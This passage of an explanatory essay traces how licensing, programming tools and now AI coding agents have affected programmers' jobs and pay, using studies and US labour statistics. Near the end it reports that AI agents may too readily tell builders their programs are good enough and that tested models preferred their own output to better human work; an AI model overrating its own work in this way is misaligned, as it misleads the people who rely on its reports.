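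The licence explains why compounding could disappear without a surge in new pharmacists. Growing demand is a better explanation for the rise in pay, which the licence alone can't explain because states had required it since long before then. The number of prescriptions in the US roughly doubled between the early 1990s and 2010 as the population aged and more people got drug insurance.

Training also became longer. Pharmacy degrees took four years from the 1930s, five from the 1960s, and at least six once the doctorate became compulsory for new pharmacists in the early 2000s. People will study for an extra year only if they expect higher pay afterwards, but the necessary increase is modest. Over a 40-year career, at an interest rate of 5%, a raise of about 6% would make up for the lost year of income, and tuition would add something to that. Longer training could therefore explain part of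 the rise in pay, but not a large part, unless it also kept many people from applying.

New duties seem to have mattered too, although it is hard to say how much. A federal law of 1990 led states to require pharmacists to offer patients advice on their medicines, and by 2009 every state let them give vaccinations. Drug Channels (2025), an industry blog, reports that the number of pharmacists in hospitals, where they advise doctors on treatment, rose from about 68,000 in 2010 to nearly 100,000 in 2024. This looks like specialisation, in which machines take over the old expert task and pharmacists take on another. Pharmacists' associations had to lobby for years for the new duties.

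The past decade helps to separate these explanations, because pharmacists' pay advantage over other health workers shrank even though the licence, the long degree and the new duties remained. Drug Channels (2026) calculates that pharmacists earned about 54% more than the average health practitioner ten years ago and 30% more in 2025. One likely cause is that universities opened dozens of new pharmacy schools, and the annual number of graduates roughly doubled between 2000 and the late 2010s. Drugstore chains were also closing shops. A licence sets the requirements for entering an occupation, but if enough people are willing to meet them, the number of workers can still outgrow demand. Pharmacists remain very well paid, with a median of $137,480 in 2024 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pharmacists*.

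### What a licence can protect

Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) found that licensing reduced the number of people doing a job by 17–27% on average. Their paper, *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared neighbouring areas on either side of state borders where only one state required a licence for the job. In the supply and demand formula used earlier for software, a licence holds down S, the number of people able to do the job at a given wage, even when a machine has made the work easier.

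How well a licence protects pay depends on what the law reserves for licence holders. A pharmacist's licence covers dispensing prescription drugs, which patients can't legally get any other way. A London cab driver's licence covers picking up passengers in the street, so it didn't stop passengers from booking other cars through an app. Translators in the US generally need no certificate, but most states require one for court interpreters, which protects that part of the work from cheaper beginners using translation apps. The New York printers had something like a private licence, because their union controlled who could set type at the big newspapers. This protected members' wages for years, but the union couldn't stop offices from setting their own type on a Macintosh.

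There is no general licence for writing software. American engineering boards introduced a professional exam for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the boards withdrew it in 2019. Few employers had asked for it, and almost anybody could legally write software without it.

Regulators do control some software by regulating the product that contains it. The maker of an insulin pump has to show the US Food and Drug Administration that the pump's software is safe, and aircraft makers face similar rules. These rules can sustain demand for people who know how to test a design and document the results. But they don't reserve that work for people with a particular degree, so a company could use fewer or less trained developers if it still satisfied the regulator.

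## Did earlier programming tools make programmers cheaper?

Companies have sold tools for easier programming since the 1950s, often promising that untrained people could use them. No licensing requirement kept newcomers out of programming, so if easier tools are enough to lower pay, the effect should have appeared long before AI.

### FORTRAN, COBOL and the shortage of the 1960s

Early programmers wrote in machine language or assembly language, in which each line stands for roughly one instruction to a particular computer. They had to decide where in memory to keep every number. On some machines they also chose where to put each instruction on a spinning magnetic drum, so it would pass under the reading head when the computer needed it.

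John Backus led the IBM team that set out to automate this work with FORTRAN. Backus (1981) writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that in 1954, programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and a quarter to a half of the computer's time went on finding errors. Programming and debugging could therefore take up three quarters of the budget. With FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, an engineer could write a formula in notation close to ordinary algebra, and a program called a compiler turned it into machine instructions. One aim was for engineers and scientists to write their own programs.

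FORTRAN achieved much of what IBM had hoped. Backus (1958) reports in *Automatic Programming* that it was soon producing more than half of the instructions for some sixty sites with an IBM 704 computer. According to careful records kept by one contract programming firm, each working instruction cost about a quarter as much as before. Programming and debugging had previously made up half to three quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so the total cost fell by roughly 40–55%.

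COBOL followed in 1960 and was meant for business. Its designers wanted programs to read almost like English, but according to Museo de Informática's *The COBOL Programming Language*, rigid rules and more than 300 reserved words made them wordy and hard to read. General Electric went further, saying its G-WIZ compiler would let managers do their own programming. IBM advertised the language PL/I with "Susie Meyers", a young woman who had never programmed but could supposedly handle both commercial and scientific work.

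These examples come from *Software as Labor Process*, Ensmenger and Aspray's history of programming work. *Software as Labor Process* also describes how open the occupation was. Some private schools required only that students be 18, have a high-school diploma and be able to pay. People with doctorates worked as equals alongside people who had never been to college. Several associations tried to introduce certificates, but none gained control over who could become a programmer.

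Programmers' pay rose despite the new tools. By 1967 the United States had about 100,000 programmers and, by one widely quoted estimate, needed 50,000 more immediately. *Fortune* wrote that year that competition for programmers had probably made programming the country's best-paid technical occupation. Some New York firms gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them jobs on release.

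FORTRAN and COBOL had made programs cheaper, but demand for programs grew as the number of computers in the country rose from a few thousand in 1960 to tens of thousands by 1970. Beginners didn't necessarily benefit. In 1968 a research group on computer personnel complained of "growing hordes" of programmers and analysts without any common standards, while employers still couldn't find enough experienced people. Easier entry seems to have produced a surplus of novices.

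### Did managers turn programming into factory work?

The idea of splitting programming into skilled and unskilled parts is older than FORTRAN. In the late 1940s, the mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann divided it into six steps. A scientist would do the first five, from stating the problem mathematically to tracing how the machine would work through it. A "coder", usually a woman, would write the result in machine-readable form. On ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, this division soon broke down. Coders often had to redo part of the analysis to finish their own step, and as they became more skilled, some scientists left all six steps to them.

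In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), the sociologist Philip Kraft argued that managers were dividing up programming as Braverman said they had divided up the crafts. By then many firms had a hierarchy in which systems analysts decided what a system should do, programmers worked out how, and coders wrote the instructions. Kraft thought that most programmers already only carried out work others had assigned, and that managers wanted to replace them with cheaper, less skilled people.

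Kraft saw structured programming as the main part of this effort. Early programs could jump from any line to any other, which made them hard to follow. Structured programming allows only a few standard patterns, such as repeating a step until some condition holds. This makes it easier for a colleague to take over a program, and Kraft argued that managers could therefore replace the person who wrote it more easily. Kraft also objected to ready-made pieces of code and to teams in which a chief programmer directs the others. Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, took a similar view of structured programming in *In the Name of Efficiency* (1979). Both had interviewed programmers and managers, and both concluded that the work had become less creative.

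Dijkstra (1978), in *A book review*, replied that Kraft had little evidence. Dijkstra was a computer scientist who had helped to create structured programming, so he was hardly neutral. The review argues that machines had taken over the clerical parts of programming and left the harder parts, while customers were asking for more ambitious programs. On this account, older programmers with little formal training might lose their jobs because the work had become too difficult for them, which is specialisation rather than deskilling. Dijkstra didn't offer much evidence either, beyond saying that he had never met a manager foolish enough to swap experienced programmers for cheap ones.

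Kraft's forecasts did badly. *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, a column written about three decades later, points out that maintenance, the work of correcting and changing existing programs, never became the routine job that Kraft and Greenbaum expected. Meanwhile, newer methods that nobody accused of deskilling had replaced structured programming. Ensmenger and Aspray agree that managers seriously tried to depend less on programmers, but think Kraft too readily believed the management literature's claims about its tools and methods. Programmers could also leave jobs they found too rigid, and about a quarter changed employer each year. In *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, Nathan Ensmenger adds that programmers' skills combined business and technical knowledge, which were usually kept separate. That would have made it hard to give all the thinking to one group and all the coding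 to another.

Steven Dubnoff and Kraft later surveyed software specialists around Boston. *The Information Systems Profession* (Orlikowski and Baroudi, 1988) reports that women were overrepresented in the two lowest-paid specialisations, maintenance and documentation. Women supervised others about as often as men did but rarely controlled budgets or set a department's direction, even when their education and experience were similar to men's. The survey shows that the occupation had a lower tier, but one survey can't show whether skill requirements were falling. Low pay in maintenance may also have depended as much on who did the work as on how hard it was.

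Orlikowski and Baroudi recommend separating changes in jobs from changes in the value of a person's knowledge. The job required less of programmers when new operating systems took over the chores they had handled in a language called JCL, and more when employers began to ask for DB2, a database system. Both changes could happen to the same programmer in the same year, and someone who knew only JCL would have been worse off even if the job as a whole had become more demanding.

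### Applications without programmers

By the 1980s, promoters were again predicting that users would do without programmers. In *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982), James Martin, a well-known computing consultant, argued that computers were multiplying so much faster than programmers that many computers would have to be put to work without programmers. The Butler Cox Foundation (1985), a research service for large companies, noted that many users had stopped asking for programs because they expected their computer department to be too slow and expensive.

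Martin's solution was the fourth-generation language, or 4GL. In COBOL, a programmer had to spell out how to open a file, read each record and add up the totals. In many 4GLs, users could name the report they wanted, such as sales by region, and leave the steps to the software. *Productivity in the Fourth Generation* (Green, 1984) described severalfold productivity gains, but from six cases chosen because they had succeeded. Later comparisons with COBOL gave mixed results. In one, development with a 4GL ranged from 15% faster to 90% slower, while in another it took about a fifth to a quarter of the effort needed with COBOL.

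Tech Monitor looked back in 1990 on a decade of sales pitches telling COBOL programmers that they would soon be redundant. COBOL still accounted for over 40% of new systems in the United States. 4GLs were good at common jobs and often bad at unusual ones. One user spent two weeks forcing a 4GL to produce a bar code, which would have taken an hour in an ordinary language. The article also cites a survey of where the money for a software project went:

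| Stage | Share of total cost |
|---|---|
| Requirements, analysis and design | 11% |
| Writing the code | 7% |
| Testing | 15% |
| Maintenance | 67% |

On these figures, a tool that wrote all the code at no cost would have made software only 7% cheaper. Such a tool could have saved far more in the 1950s. Backus et al. (1957), in *Fortran Automatic Coding System*, say that making the general plan was often a small job compared with working out and coding the machine's procedures.

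Design-automation tools, known as CASE, covered a larger part of the work. Analysts drew diagrams of a system, and the software checked them for consistency and generated some of the code. Suppliers promised to automate much of development, but in one survey users and their managers estimated the average productivity gain at only about 10%, and many companies bought tools that nobody used.

Spreadsheets came much closer to Martin's vision. VisiCalc, which went on sale in 1979, let an office manager build a budget that recalculated itself, without writing a conventional program. In 2005 Christopher Scaffidi and colleagues forecast that by 2012 about 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work, and 13 million would say they did some programming, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. Most of the 13 million would have other occupations, like the marketers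 and teachers in Voss's account who build software with AI. Spreadsheet users probably took some work from professional programmers, but few firms would have paid a programmer to write a departmental budget.

Visual Basic, which Microsoft released in 1991, let people write Windows programs without much of the intricate code previously needed. They could draw a window with buttons, then write a few lines of code to set what each button did. Many office workers made small programs this way, and some became professional developers.

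People kept predicting that non-programmers would build software. In 2000, *High-Level Program Development* predicted that people who knew the business, rather than programmers, would do most development. In 2018, *The Future of Software Is No Code* quoted an executive at Quick Base, which sells "low-code" and "no-code" tools, saying that managers would increasingly build things themselves. These tools let users put together forms and approval steps on a screen. They work well for tasks like holiday requests, but the user still has to decide what happens when a manager is away or two requests clash. As Haacked's *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers* (2009) argues, an employer who gives this work to a business person still has a programmer, because that person has become one.

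### How much of the change is only a new job title?

In the US, work seems to have shifted from writing code towards deciding what the code should do. In the government's household survey, the number of computer programmers rose from 443,000 in 1983 to 699,000 in 2000, while the number of systems analysts and computer scientists rose from 276,000 to about 1.8 million.

A separate survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, allows a closer comparison after 2000. Its 2022 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023).

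| | Jobs, 2000 | Jobs, 2022 | Average pay, 2000 | Average pay, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 531,000 | 133,000 | $61,000 | $102,800 |
| Software developers | 639,000 | 1,535,000 | $70,500 | $132,900 |
| Both together | 1,170,000 | 1,668,000 | $66,200 | $130,500 |
| All US occupations | – | – | $32,900 | $61,900 |

Three quarters of the programming jobs disappeared, and programmers' pay fell from 1.85 to 1.66 times the national average. The number of developers more than doubled, while their pay stayed at about 2.15 times the average.

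Some of this is certainly relabelling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* says that the two jobs overlap in some businesses and that programmers can become developers with experience. If the better-paid programmers got the new title first, that alone would have lowered average pay among those still called programmers.

Relabelling can explain at most 44% of the growth in developer jobs. Between 2000 and 2022, the number of programmers fell by 398,000 and the number of developers rose by 896,000. Even if every missing programmer had become a "developer", about half a million developer jobs would still be new. Moving people between the two titles can't affect their combined figures. Together, the two occupations grew by 43%, compared with about 14% for all US employment, and their average pay rose from 2.0 to 2.1 times the national average.

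It is harder to say how much of the 44% was a real change in what people did. The Bureau expects automation to keep reducing programming work and developers to take over some of the more skilled programming tasks, which would be a real change. But American firms also sent a lot of coding to India and other countries after 2000, which would have reduced the number of programmers even if no tool had improved.

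The survey's categories also changed. In 2000 it split developers, then called "software engineers", into two groups. In 2019 and 2020 it counted software testers together with developers, so comparing 2020 with 2022 understates developers' growth. Web developers had no separate category until the early 2010s.

### Web developers after website builders

Web development is probably the closest earlier parallel to what AI might do. In the mid-1990s, making even a simple website meant learning HTML, the language used to tell a browser how to display a page. WordPress, released in 2003, and services such as Squarespace and Wix then let a restaurant owner choose a template, type in the menu and publish the site the same day. Anyone could enter the field, and the tools did nearly all of the technical work on a simple site.

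If this had turned web development into ordinary work, pay should have fallen, at least for lower-paid developers. The employer survey used the same definition of a web developer from 2012 to 2018, so those years give the most reliable comparison.

| Web developers | 2012 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 103,000 | 127,000 | +24% |
| Pay below which the lowest tenth earned | $33,600 | $37,900 | +13% |
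| Median pay | $62,500 | $69,400 | +11% |
| Pay above which the highest tenth earned | $105,200 | $124,500 | +18% |

Prices rose by 9–10% over the same years, and median pay for all US workers rose by about 11%. Web developers' pay therefore kept pace with that of other workers. It rose faster among the best-paid developers and didn't fall even among the lowest-paid.

These figures miss the people most exposed to website builders. Around a quarter of web developers worked for themselves in 2012, and many of them made simple sites for small businesses. Website builders had also been around for years by then, so the figures wouldn't show any earlier fall in pay.

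The price of a simple site has dropped, since a template costs a few dollars a month. But as with translators' rates, hourly pay also depends on how much faster the work goes. A freelancer who charged $2,000 for a site that took 40 hours earned $50 an hour. With WordPress, the same freelancer might charge $600 for ten hours' work and earn $60 an hour, as long as there were enough customers. Nobody seems to have tracked freelancers' hourly earnings well enough to say whether this was typical.

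There is better evidence that complex work grew. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, describes how successful websites became more complicated even as simple ones became easier to make. Shops wanted online payment and stock control, and then phone versions of their sites. Development split into "frontend" work on what visitors see and "backend" work on the databases behind it. Much of the backend work probably went to people the survey counts as software developers.

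By 2022 web developers earned $87,600 on average, about a third less than software developers. The gap fits the idea that work that is easier to enter pays less, but it was no wider than in 2012. Between 2018 and 2022 the survey created a separate category for web and digital interface designers, which may explain some of the apparent sharp drop in the number of web developers, to 89,000. The new category had 97,000 people, who earned $101,700 on average.

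Website builders seem to have taken over simple sites without lowering pay for employed web developers. That counts against the claim that easy entry must ruin an occupation. But the builders could only handle simple sites, so developers could move into more complex work.

### Does each new layer create more programmers?

O'Reilly argues that the number of programmers soon grew after each new layer of abstraction, from assembly language to FORTRAN to web frameworks. Each layer hid details that programmers had previously needed to know, and some people called it the end of programming. O'Reilly doesn't believe AI will be different.

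The record supports O'Reilly on the numbers, but it doesn't show that the tools caused the growth. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) reports that the computer performance available for the same money had risen about a millionfold over the previous three decades. Cheap computers would have created a great deal of work for programmers even if they had kept using the tools of 1960. An occupation can also grow while many of its workers do badly, which may have happened to those who remained programmers after 2000.

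Brooks also offers a reason why earlier tools left so much for people to do. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, separated the essential difficulty of software, which lies in working out exactly what a program must do in every situation, from accidental difficulties such as clumsy languages and slow machines. The big gains of the past had come from removing accidental difficulties. If a tool removes a share *a* of all the work, the same people can produce at most

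1 / (1 − a)

times as much software. Removing half of the work doubles output. A tenfold gain requires removing nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that accidental work still took up that much of a programmer's time. Brooks therefore expected little from AI, because "The hard thing about building software is deciding what one wants to say".

AI in 1986 mostly meant systems that followed rules collected from human experts. Today's coding agents can fill gaps in a vague request, test the result and fix what fails, so they can do more than accidental work. On the 1990 cost figures, a tool that wrote all the code would make software 7% cheaper. If it also halved the cost of testing and maintenance, software would be 48% cheaper.

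Demand determines whether a saving of that size would help developers. O'Reilly imagines that AI makes programmers ten times as productive while the number of useful things to program grows twentyfold, so the world needs twice as many programmers. If that number grew only fivefold, the world would need half as many. Neither calculation would apply to software that agents could build and maintain without a programmer. Earlier tools didn't raise that possibility, because a compiler needs someone to specify the program first.

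Reading code could also stop being a necessary skill, as reading machine language did. Hardly any programmers look at the machine instructions a compiler produces, because compilers are so dependable. Agents' code would have to become equally dependable before programmers could stop reading it.

Earlier tools mostly benefited the people who decided how a program should work, while those who wrote code to someone else's design lost ground. An agent that could be trusted with the design as well would compete with the people who did best between 2000 and 2022, so their success in those years is weak evidence of how they would fare against it.

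## Can people without training now do a professional developer's work?

People who have never learned to program can now make programs that run, and a great many do. But a developer's job also includes making the program fit for other people to use and knowing whether it does the right thing.

An app for managing school trips works once a teacher can open it, add a trip and see which parents have given permission. It is fit for others when 300 families can use it on different phones, the records survive a server failure, and someone can add a question to the form next year. It is right only if every child with a nut allergy appears on the kitchen's list and no parent can read another family's medical notes. The teacher can see that the form opens, but she can't tell just by using the app whether the medical notes are private.

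### Making a program that works

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman who built a school-trips app for herself and her colleagues by vibe coding, which means telling an AI what a program should do and judging the result by running it rather than by reading the code. Google's tool made significant mistakes, but she found them by testing and ended up with the app she wanted. She was unusually well prepared, having taken an online course, built a portfolio of more than 20 pieces of work with Google's AI, and written a specification before she started. The case study concludes that almost anybody can vibe-code, but one person's success is not enough evidence for that.

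Her knowledge of school trips may have mattered more than any knowledge of code. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that expertise in the program's subject, rather than skill at coding, helped people succeed more often and recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the agent, and a session can look successful even if the code has a fault nobody noticed. Still, the finding fits the earlier example of the nurse who knows better than any developer what a rota system should do.

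People also seem to improve on what an agent produces alone, at least on small jobs. *VibeJam* (2026) describes a test in which 13 students working with an agent built 22 websites that were better than the agent's own. Five computer science students who tried the same system found that its agent, which ran the 2025 model GPT-4.1, struggled with complex, multi-step requests. Newer agents handle such requests better and may need less direction. The most useful experiment would be to give untrained people and professional developers the same current agent and the same job, then have experts inspect the results, but nobody seems to have run it.

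Without such a trial, the best evidence of entry is the amount of new software. Voss collected these figures in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*:

| Sign | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| New App Store submissions | Up 24% in 2025, after eight years of decline; up 80% in early 2026 on a year before | Appfigures, a market-research firm |
| New GitHub accounts | 36 million in a year | GitHub (vendor's own figure) |
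| New GitHub repositories (project folders) | 121 million in a year | GitHub (vendor's own figure) |
| Vibe coders who aren't developers | 63% | Vercel (vendor's own figure) |
| Lovable users who aren't developers | 60% | Lovable (vendor's own figure) |

The App Store figure is probably the best evidence, because publishing an app costs $99 and requires passing Apple's review, while a GitHub account is free. But it doesn't show who made the apps, and a professional who used to publish one a year may now publish five. Voss thinks many of the makers are beginners solving their own problems, because growth shifted from games to productivity, utility and lifestyle apps, but that shift is weak evidence at best. Vercel and Lovable sell tools for building software without training, so they benefit from showing that untrained people use them.

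Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge, an older site for free software. Most of the new apps don't seem to be taking many customers from existing ones. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports no rise in total use and a growing share of new apps that failed to reach even a modest audience. An app without an audience isn't much competition for a developer, though it may still suit the person who made it.

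### Who gains most from AI help?

If AI helped weak developers much more than strong ones, untrained people might be catching up too. The best-known experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does, partly because they tested different generations of tools.

The oldest results come from 2022 and 2023, when AI mostly completed lines of code as a developer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer gave a random selection of developers early access to GitHub Copilot. The study counted pull requests, which are finished pieces of work that a developer submits for review.

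Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, followed about 100,000 American developers on GitHub up to the end of 2024. They trained a program to recognise code written by AI, then checked whether the same developer made more commits (saved changes) in quarters with more AI use. The study was observational, so something else, such as a new project, could have raised both AI use and commits.

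METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with more experienced people, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with the same design, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026).

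| Study | Tools | Average effect | Effect by experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | 26% more pull requests | 40% more for junior and 7% more for senior staff at Microsoft |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Mixed, up to end of 2024 | 3.6% more commits | 6.2% more for senior developers, no clear gain for newer ones |
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer | Experienced developers only |
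| METR follow-up, returning developers | Late 2025 | Tasks took 18% less time | Experienced developers only |
| METR follow-up, new recruits | Late 2025 | Tasks took 4% less time | Experienced developers only |

The gap between how much Copilot helped junior and senior staff at Microsoft looks large, but the data are noisy enough that a gap of that size would appear about one time in eight even if Copilot had helped both groups equally. The juniors had also passed Microsoft's hiring process, so they were far from untrained. A colleague, often a more senior one, reviews a pull request before it becomes part of the product, so some of a junior developer's apparent extra output depends on a senior developer's judgement.

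Newer developers in Daniotti and colleagues' data used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%, yet only the experienced ones clearly produced more. The researchers suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes. However, the study measures experience by time on GitHub, counts commits regardless of quality, and covers only Python code in open-source projects. By contrast, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which includes agents released up to 2026, found larger gains among less active developers, though a developer who is less active on GitHub may still have decades of experience.

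METR's returning developers went from being slowed down by AI to apparently being sped up within a year. On the central estimates, a task that took an hour without AI took 71 minutes with it in early 2025 and 49 minutes in the later trial. The later estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from 38% less time to 9% more. It also probably understates the speedup, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation further.

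Time saved can also overstate what people gain. METR designed a later survey of 349 technical workers around the value of their work rather than its speed, because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use an agent to make an interactive chart that would have taken days by hand. If she would never have spent days on it, the chart isn't worth days of her pay. The same applies to much of what new builders make.

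*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, suggests that AI speeds up work on new code but that the gains shrink or reverse on old, complicated code. No study has tested this directly. If it is true, a beginner building a new app is doing the kind of work AI helps with most, while most jobs at established companies involve changing existing software. The beginner's quick success would then be weak evidence that they could do the job.

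### Making it fit for other people to use

Software that people rely on has to change after it first works. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes a study in which 59 computer science students, with about five years' coding experience on average, used either a coding agent or a chatbot to build a program and then extend it.

When building the first working version, agent users were more productive than chatbot users, and their background made less difference to how well they did, so skill seemed to matter less. They gave about 6 instructions on average, against 12 for chatbot users. But when they had to extend the program, the agent users needed about 7 instructions and the chatbot users about 5. The agent users understood their code less well, which made it harder to build on. This would not have shown up if the test had ended with the first working version.

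Code written with AI isn't necessarily hard to change. Borg (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI, and others then changed the result without AI. The second group found the AI-assisted code neither clearly easier nor clearly harder to work with. This is reassuring, though only about code that professionals made with the assistants of that time. It suggests that the students' difficulty came at least partly from not knowing what their programs did. A company can give such a program to a developer who will take the time to read it, but a teacher who built an app alone depends on the agent being able to make next year's changes too.

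That hope is more reasonable than it was in 2025. If the agent can reliably extend a program, the program's owner doesn't need to understand the code, just as a car's owner doesn't need to understand the engine. But the owner has a problem when the agent gets stuck or breaks something else and they can't tell which part of the request caused it.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found that even among professionals, the amount of software released has grown far less than the amount written. This is because people still have to read the changes, decide which to accept and prepare a version for users. Michels and colleagues cite data from development teams in which time spent on code review rose by 441%. Someone building alone can skip review and publish the same day, but then nobody has checked the program.

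### Knowing whether it is right

Untrained builders seem to know that AI makes mistakes, but they are less able to deal with them. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI's code. But when something went wrong, less experienced people were more likely to ask the AI to try again than to look for the fault, and they had more trouble understanding the code.

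Non-developers were the only ones who said they never checked AI's code before using it, though only about 45% of professionals said they always did. These are self-reports, and professionals may exaggerate how careful they are. But earlier research cited by Fawzy and colleagues suggests that warning non-developers to check wouldn't be enough to close the gap, since people without formal training often missed errors in AI's code even when researchers had told them to look.

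A little training doesn't fix this quickly. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a few dozen students who built software with agents, most of whom had already worked in software development, usually as interns. While 61% of the students believed they could write instructions that got the agent to do what they wanted, only 36% believed they could judge whether its code was correct. More than half doubted that they could fix an error without help. These figures measure confidence rather than ability, and students who admit they can't tell whether code is correct may be safer than those who feel sure.

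Most of the 13 interns and junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result. One, a software engineer with a year's experience, said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." A person with no training who followed that rule would hardly use AI for programming.

Security faults are especially hard for untrained people to notice, because a program with a serious one can work perfectly in ordinary use. A teacher's school-trips app might keep every child's medical notes in one database table, where a rule should let parents read only their own child's row. If the rule is missing, each parent still sees the right page, so the teacher could test the app for a week and find nothing wrong. But anyone who knows how to send a request straight to the database can read the whole table.

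According to figures collected by Voss, an audit of apps made with Lovable found that 10% had critical faults of this kind, which exposed users' data. In a 2025 study by Veracode, a company that sells security testing, 45% of AI-generated code failed basic security tests. Neither figure measures how much of the problem comes from untrained users. Veracode tested AI-generated code regardless of who asked for it, and the audit didn't compare Lovable apps with similar apps made by professionals, who also leave databases open. The models have also improved since then. But in a company, a colleague or a security team might catch the mistake, and most people building alone have neither.

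This expertise may not stay scarce. A tool maker could have the agent check every database for missing rules before an app goes online, so the teacher would never need to know such rules exist. A check is harder to automate when nobody has written down what the program should do. An agent can't know that the kitchen needs the allergy list by Tuesday if the teacher forgot to mention it, though a good one might ask.

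One of the year's most striking examples of AI doing expert work was unusually easy to check. Game companies normally sell only the finished program, which consists of machine instructions, and keep the source code that people can read. Teams of volunteers used to spend years working backwards from a finished game to source code that would produce it. 404 Media reported that by October 2026 hobbyists were doing this with AI, and that decomp.dev, a site where they shared their progress, had announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot explained that month that the job suits agents because a computer can compare the result with the original game. An agent can try thousands of times without anyone having to judge its attempts. Many of these hobbyists could already read machine instructions, but the comparison would work just as well for someone who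 couldn't. The same check isn't possible for a new program, such as a school-trips app, because there is no original to compare it with.

### How far do agents get without a developer?

An untrained person who can't check an agent's work could still do a developer's job if the agent almost never failed. Agents are still far from that reliable on hard tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, working without help from staff, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring the training of AI models and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. These are tasks at a leading AI company, and most business software is easier to build.

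An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to somebody who can tell when it has failed. Suppose a task takes a developer three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. The average time per task is then

0.5 + (1 − success rate) × 3 hours

At a success rate of 23%, that comes to 2.8 hours, a saving of only 6%. At 46%, it is 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. An untrained person with the same agent gets 46 good results out of 100, and can tell them from the 54 bad ones only if the failures are obvious. At this level of reliability, the agent raises the output of trained people more than it replaces their training.

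An AI agent may too readily tell a builder that its program is good enough, so its judgement isn't a safe substitute for a developer's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded them by the standard it expects of its staff. None met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. Most of the tasks were research and analysis rather than ordinary software development, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

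AI has already removed most of the need for expertise in making small programs for oneself, such as a quiz or a personal budget, because the maker can usually see whether the result works. An untrained person can now also produce a convincing first version of software that holds other people's money or medical records, but finding its hidden faults, keeping it running, and deciding whether it is safe to release still require expertise.

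The boundary between work that needs a trained developer and work that doesn't is moving quickly. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in about seven months, and METR's returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it in less than a year. We can't tell from either trend when an untrained person could safely run a payment system, because the remaining failures may be the hardest to remove, and a system that is right 99% of the time can still lose many payments. Progress will probably be fastest where a computer can check the result, as with the rebuilt games. Developers' training should keep its value longest where mistakes are expensive and only someone who understands the system would notice them.

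## What has happened to software jobs and pay since 2022?

The United States has more software developers than in 2022, and they are still very well paid. But their pay has fallen a little relative to other workers', and firms are hiring far fewer beginners. The table updates the employer survey figures given above for 2000 and 2022 with the newest ones from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

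| | Jobs, May 2022 | Jobs, May 2025 | Median pay, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,535,000 | 1,687,890 | $127,260 | $132,270 | $133,080 | $135,980 |
| Computer programmers | 133,000 | 92,230 | $97,800 | $99,700 | $98,670 | $100,390 |
| Web developers | 89,000 | 70,190 | – | $84,960 | $90,930 | – |
| All US workers | 147.9 million | 155.5 million | $46,310 | $48,060 | $49,500 | $50,980 |

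The number of developers rose by 10% in three years, about twice as fast as total employment. Most of that growth came in the first year. The estimated number of developers reached about 1,657,000 by May 2023, then rose by only 2% over the next two years. Meanwhile, three in ten programming jobs and about a fifth of web development jobs disappeared. Some of those workers probably only changed job title to "developer", as in earlier decades. The combined number of developers and programmers grew by 7%.

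Consumer prices rose by 10% between May 2022 and May 2025. Median pay for all workers kept up, but developers' median pay rose by only 7%, so it buys about 3% less. Nearly all of that loss came after May 2023. Programmers lost about 7% of their purchasing power. The typical developer earned 2.75 times as much as the typical worker in 2022 and 2.67 times as much in 2025. At that rate, developers' pay would take about a century to fall to the typical worker's level.

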